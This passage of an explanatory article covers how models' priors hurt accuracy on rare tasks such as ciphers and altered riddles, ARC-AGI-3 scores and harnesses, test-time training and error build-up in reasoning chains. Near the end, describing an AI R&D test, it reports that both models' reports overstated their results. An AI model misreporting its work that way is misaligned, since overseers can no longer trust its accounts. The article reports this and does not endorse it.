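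Their explanation is that a text predictor combines two things, how well an answer fits the input and how probable the answer is as text:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto p(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times p(\text{answer})$$

Bayes' rule applies here too, but the prior now covers possible answers to a known task instead of possible tasks. With perfect decoding, the first factor would be zero for every answer except the right one, so the prior would make no difference. A trained network rarely gives a probability of exactly zero, so the prior affects which answer it chooses.

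### A rare word against a common one

Take this message, with a shift of 13:

```
Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbqr, fb or vg.
```

The coded sentence decodes to "Well, if they don't code, so be it." The same sentence with "come" would be far more common, and the two words differ by one letter. Suppose the network decodes a letter correctly 95% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other 25 letters, at 0.2% each. It is then 0.95/0.002, or 475, times as likely to decode that letter as "d" when the word is "code" as when it is "come". But if the sentence with "come" appears a thousand times as often in text, the odds after decoding a "d" are still 1,000 to 475 in favor of "come", the wrong answer.

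| Accuracy per letter | Evidence for "code" | Probability of "code" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 : 1 | 18% |
| 95% | 475 : 1 | 32% |
| 99% | 2,475 : 1 | 71% |
| 99.9% | 24,975 : 1 | 96% |

If the word is "come" and the letter is decoded as "m", the evidence and the prior both favor "come", so its probability is above 99.9% in every row. Poor decoding therefore does much more harm when the right answer is rare.

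McCoy and colleagues tested this by putting one implausible word into each of 100 ordinary sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the more plausible sentence more often than the right one. GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own" in "a bridge of their owl", and "otters" to "others" in "collaborate with otters". With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, some answers had nothing to do with the message. It turned a sentence about a doctor of humanities into the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When the model gets almost no usable evidence from the message, its answer depends almost entirely on the prior, which is high for famous quotations.

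### Three predictions from 2023

The study predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks, on improbable outputs and, to a lesser extent, on improbable inputs. A model gets less practice on a rare task in training, so its decoding is noisier, as in the upper rows of the table. Output probability matters whenever the model is uncertain, while input probability should matter only when the model needs experience with that particular input.

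To keep difficulty roughly fixed, the researchers paired common tasks with similar but rare ones. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

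Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so explanations of ciphers often do too. The common formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The cipher pair is the most convincing evidence, because a shift of 2 takes the same steps as a shift of 3. Sorting in reverse might be harder in itself, so the researchers also tested sorting numbers, where web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

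To test the effect of output probability, the researchers started with sentences from news articles, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the result. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a news sentence and 53% of the time when it was a shuffled one. Both models also counted more accurately when the correct number was common in text than when it was just above or below a common one. For example, GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29.

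Input probability had a weaker effect. GPT-4 encoded 21% of news sentences correctly with a shift of 13, compared with 11% of shuffled ones, but input probability made no significant difference when GPT-4 reversed lists or formed acronyms. With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because two such shifts return each letter to where it started. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and encoded only 21%. Decoding puts the English in the output, so this gap suggests that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input. But gibberish also takes more tokens to write than English, which gives GPT-4 more chances to make a mistake when encoding.

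### OpenAI's o1 and later models

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave a preview version some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer, it tended to generate more tokens when the answer was improbable.

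For o1, the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. With acronyms, it got 100% right for first letters and 99.9% for second letters. But scores this high can hide a difference in difficulty, and o1 used far more tokens on the second letters. On a harder sorting task that used only words starting with "i", it again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. With ciphers, o1 did about equally well on shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a probable sentence, but worse on the rarer shift of 12 when it wasn't. The calculation for "code" and "come" implies the same pattern, since noisier decoding mostly causes errors when the prior favours a wrong answer.

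A similar pattern appears in reading comprehension. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compares sentences like "The cat that the dog chased meowed" with implausible ones of the same structure, in which a mailman might seat a waiter. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on both kinds when the sentences had one or two nested clauses. The gap in favor of plausible sentences then grew with each extra clause, to more than 9 percentage points with six. The prior doesn't explain everything, because plausible content lowered accuracy on questions about what an action led to.

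Newer models make fewer errors on simple tasks, which limits how much frequency can affect their accuracy. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test with six models. Their combined accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. On one item, GPT-5.4 gave 0 correct answers out of 100 without reasoning and 100 out of 100 with it, while two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The test didn't compare common and rare counts, so it didn't measure the effect of frequency directly.

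The prior is easiest to see when there is no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Because the strings were random, every shift was equally plausible, but each model favoured some over others. One version of Gemma 3 strongly preferred a single shift, possibly because of Caesar's cipher. The answers were numbers, so the models may also prefer certain numbers regardless of the task.

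### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Changing a detail in a well-known problem can show whether a model works out the answer or recalls it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple instead of 13, the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

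The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy versions in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams, and kept the logic the same. These are some of the results for those 64 puzzles:

| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle probably caused some of the errors. For o3, the difference was only about three puzzles.

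In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. For example, "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) became "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly). Without extended reasoning, nine models averaged 84.9% correct on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. In about nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles, the model answered as if there were still a trick.

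To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But memorising a riddle doesn't always prevent a model from solving the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet Opus solved 34.6% of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86.0%.

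Models sometimes give a remembered answer instead of the correct one. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites maths problems to ask for a different quantity. In one case, a model correctly reached −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative. It calculated 100 − |−1| as 20, the answer to the original problem. Models gave the original answer less often for newer benchmarks, which they are less likely to have seen in training. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar error with the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle in which a game-show contestant should switch doors. Several models still recommended switching in a version where that is wrong.

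When models fail on an unfamiliar version of a task, they aren't always recalling the answer to the familiar version. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs tasks about real facts with invented tasks of the same structure. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented tasks, but the wrong answers rarely matched the real facts. Familiar material seems to make the reasoning itself easier, though the cause is still unknown.

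### When it is right to use a prior

Relying on a prior is often correct. Suppose 1,000 coded messages say "come" and one says "code". If a model decodes each letter with 95% accuracy and its errors are spread evenly over the other 25 letters, it will read the third letter as "d" in about two of the "come" messages and probably in the "code" message. "Come" is therefore the better guess even when the third letter is read as "d". McCoy and colleagues agree that this tendency can be useful, for example when a model corrects typos. They also chose improbable sentences on purpose, so their results don't show that the prior causes more errors than it prevents in ordinary use.

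This defence works only if the evidence itself is uncertain and the prior matches the messages people send. In a cipher, the message is exact, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's decoding, and a more careful calculation can reduce it. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that set out a strategy improved decoding more for rare shifts than for common ones. The frequencies of web text are also a poor guide if the message is a password or a deliberately odd sentence.

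Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence of the models they studied, since questions that look like riddles usually do have a trick. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed one. The defence is weaker here than for noisy decoding because the changed words are visible in the prompt. If the user misquoted the riddle, the most helpful response would be to answer the question as written and mention the original. The study's prompt asked for "one definitive answer", so the models had little opportunity to do that.

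## How do current systems solve unfamiliar tasks?

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, players must work out the rules and the goal themselves, whereas the prompts for ciphers and riddles state the task. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reports that the designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and characters that pursue goals.

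Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed. So when the foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that some people solved each one. A typical person may not be able to solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent exploring. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions (roughly the median among people who finished it) and a model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

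$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only 1/15 of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every such game would score 6.7% at the human pace and 1.7% at half that pace. A score near zero can therefore hide some progress.

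### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* page tracks the scores, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, compares how recent models did in two different set-ups. These scores are for a set of 55 games that ARC Prize keeps off the public site:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
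|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The *Results* page doesn't say which set-up produced Fable's 97.7%, but the other recent scores on that page match the last column.

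In the standard set-up, the model's private reasoning disappears after each move, and only the notes in its written reply carry over. The other set-up keeps the reasoning and summarises the old parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. These two changes had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its software, while ARC Prize prefers one simple set-up for all models to make comparisons fair.

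ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other. Even with the effort set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping the rest of the conversation. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 per game attempted by human testers.

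### Wrong theories in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays that include the models' reasoning. The models often identified what an action did without working out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to recreate the target pattern.

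The models also misidentified the games as ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. Sometimes they won a level with an incorrect theory of how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions based on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept acting on the same theory and did not recover.

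ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5's explanations often included the right one but kept moving on to others. In Bayesian terms, it is as if Opus's posterior narrowed too early and GPT-5.5's stayed spread across many theories. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.5's standard runs didn't include its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to use special runs that prompted it for explanations.

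GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules, positions and plans. One of its notes, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, lists a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. When it could keep its reasoning between moves, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen.

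In the standard set-up, the notes must matter because they are all the model keeps from earlier moves. But older models could write notes too, so the notes don't explain how Astra worked out the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not identify a specific cause.

Practice on similar games might explain part of the improvement. The foundation suspects that this happened with its two earlier grid-puzzle benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one test, Gemini 3 matched numbers to the puzzles' usual colours although the prompt never mentioned them. There is no comparable evidence about Astra, and the designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

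### From a single prediction to a loop

A network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. When a model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from that result, so writing gives the model more steps and a memory. The weights stay fixed, so this is still in-context learning, but the model produces much of its own context.

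Feedback helps by letting a model search for a solution one part at a time. Suppose that a solution consists of ten choices, and the model has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right. It would need about ten billion attempts on average if it could test only complete solutions, but about 100 if it could test each choice separately. In a game, a model can also test two theories against each other by trying an action for which they predict different results.

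*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes Schema, software that Zeng, Wang and colleagues built around this process. The model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has observed so far, and uses it to plan before acting. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without Schema and 95.4% with it, using the same weights. The 95.4% is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Still, these factors seem too small to explain the 82-point gap.

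Smaller models can also benefit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on one graphics processor with no internet access. The agent tests its hypotheses with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any one component.

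Extra software doesn't always help. A set of tools designed by researchers at Duke raised Opus 4.6's score on one public game from 0% to 97.1% but left its score on another at 0%. ARC Prize reports that one winning entry in an early round of the 2026 competition did best with all its extra software switched off.

Reinforcement learning changes the model before it attempts the task. It raises the probability of reasoning that led to rewarded answers, and it works best when a program can check the answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could use this to cover a whole benchmark. A model generates practice tasks and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that succeeded. After training on millions of such tasks, the model would hardly find the test tasks unfamiliar. Similarly, models in the earlier regression experiments could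 solve new tasks after training on enough others of the same kind.

### Training on the test examples

Some systems go further and change the weights for the task at hand, which researchers call test-time training. If a puzzle comes with $N$ input-output pairs, the system takes steps of gradient descent on those pairs:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)$$

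Here $\eta$ is the step size. The system then answers the puzzle's query with the new weights $\theta'$. This isn't in-context learning, since the weights change. No prompt can make an ideal predictor consider a task outside the support of its prior, but training can, because it changes the predictor itself. Training still needs an inductive bias.

Test-time training produced the first strong results for neural networks on ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow one hidden rule. In 2024 it reached 53.5% on the private puzzles. A year later, a model with 4 billion weights won the competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). That model had also trained on artificial puzzles, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of test-time training. By December 2026 the winning score was 91.25%, and a model trained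 from scratch with only 76 million weights had reached 35.7% on the public leaderboard.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer with no pretraining. It trains for an hour and a half on pairs from many puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles. It also learns a separate vector for each puzzle, which resembles a task vector but comes from gradient descent instead of a prompt. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

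### A new task made of known steps

Tong and colleagues, whose theorems on unsupported instructions assume a familiar task, also consider tasks with a prior of zero. A model may be able to do such a task in $K$ steps, each of which is a familiar task. Suppose it has learned to add numbers of up to six digits and now has to add 4,738,216 and 2,694,517. It could set the last digits aside and proceed like this:

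```
473,821 + 269,451 = 743,272
743,272 x 10 = 7,432,720
6 + 7 = 13
Combine 7,432,720 and 13: 7,432,733
```

If the prompt demonstrates each step $N$ times, Tong and colleagues prove that for large enough $N$ the probability of the right answer falls short of 1 by at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k\right]$$

As in the single-task theorem, the first term is the remaining doubt about which task the step requires, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the model's distance from an ideal predictor. Suppose there are five steps with $\beta_k = 1$, $\alpha_k = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon_k = 0.01$. The bound is 8.7% with 7 demonstrations and 5.0% with 14. More demonstrations barely lower it further, because the five model errors still add up to 5%. A single step that the examples leave unclear can spoil the whole plan, since reducing $\alpha_k$ to 0.1 for just one step raises the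 bound with 7 demonstrations to 58%.

The researchers tested this with Llama-3.2-3B and seven-digit addition. A plan that used only operations the model had practised gave steadier probabilities for the right result from step to step than a plan that included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps. The second plan did worse than answering directly. This is unsurprising, because the model couldn't reliably do those additions in isolation and only the first plan's operations received extra training, so the experiment illustrates the bound more than it tests it.

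The theorem also assumes the plan is given, so it explains how a model can carry out a new task with familiar steps, but not how the model finds those steps.

### How errors build up

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, study a model that has trained on single steps and has to chain $T$ of them together. If each step produces $k$ tokens, and $R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$ given correct earlier steps, then the loss on the final answer satisfies

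$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss on one token. The argument is short. As in Hahn and Goyal's bound, a wrong first choice costs at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the average loss over a step that contains one is at least $0.69/k$. A small average loss therefore means that few steps go wrong, and the chance that any step in the chain goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. With 10 tokens per step and an average loss of 0.001, each step fails at most 1.4% of the time, and a chain of 20 steps at most 29% of the time.

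Part of the loss comes from having only $n$ training examples for each step. The same network handles every step, so for a chain of $T$ steps the bound on this part grows as $\sqrt{T/n}$, doubling when the chain is four times as long. The errors of even the best available model can still add up in full, and the paper constructs a task in which they do.

If steps fail independently, the chance that a whole chain succeeds falls quickly:

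| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the model can correct nine out of ten errors before continuing, the effect is about the same as moving down one row.

Real chains can do worse than this. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to apply five operations, such as reversing or rotating, to short strings of symbols. The training sets had similar numbers of steps in total:

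| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Chains of 3 steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Chains of 3 steps, final answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

In the first row, 91.8% accuracy on three steps implies about 97.2% per step. At that rate, accuracy on nine steps would have been 77%, but it was 22.3%. The steps must have become harder, probably because long chains produce strings and lists of remaining operations unlike those in the training data. The theory allows for this by adding an error term for each mismatched step. Training on short chains reduced the problem, and writing out the steps was essential.

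The model also has to write down everything the next step needs. When each step left out the list of remaining operations and the current input, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step chains but hardly changed on three-step chains. The drop resembles the gap on ARC-AGI-3 between models that keep their earlier reasoning and models that lose it.

### A proof and a training method

The ARC games are new, but people had already designed and solved them. Open problems in mathematics test novelty more strongly, because no solution exists for a model to retrieve. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring at work in both the proof and ARC-AGI-3.

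*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At a rate of one undetected error per million lines, a proof that long would contain about 17 errors. Automatic checking stops errors from building up, so the proof's length matters much less. The proof is weaker evidence that a model can find the whole plan alone. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

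A test by Epoch AI in October, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had a different outcome. Researchers asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models that were already familiar with the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so finding the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

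These cases differ in several ways. The two models unfamiliar with the method were several months older than the proof, and the test covered only one invention. Feedback was also much poorer, because Lean checks each step exactly, while a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy, and a small improvement may be due to chance.

### Was the limit overcome, or did it move?

These results may mean that current systems are no longer limited to familiar tasks. A language model never gives any token a probability of zero, so it has some chance of writing any program, and a program can express any rule that a computer can follow. If the system can also run and test what it writes, it could in principle find any such rule. In ARC-AGI-3, the models were given no plan or even a goal, and they worked out both in fewer actions than most people need.

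The other interpretation is that the limit has moved from carrying out a task to finding the right way to break it into parts. A solution may have a nonzero probability and still be too unlikely to find. A model that gives each token of a 100-token program a probability of 95% will write the whole program about once in 170 attempts, but at 50% per token it would need about $10^{30}$ attempts. Familiar parts and frequent feedback make the search feasible, so what a model learned in training still affects which new solutions it can find. The spring replays fit this interpretation, since Opus had found both actions it needed in the paint game but failed to combine them.

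Current models have largely solved planning in small games with fixed rules, so the second reading now applies mainly to tasks where feedback is scarce or the useful steps are unknown. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper said in April that models do well when they know enough about a field and have an exact way to check answers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis met both conditions, and the training-method test met the second only in part. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones.
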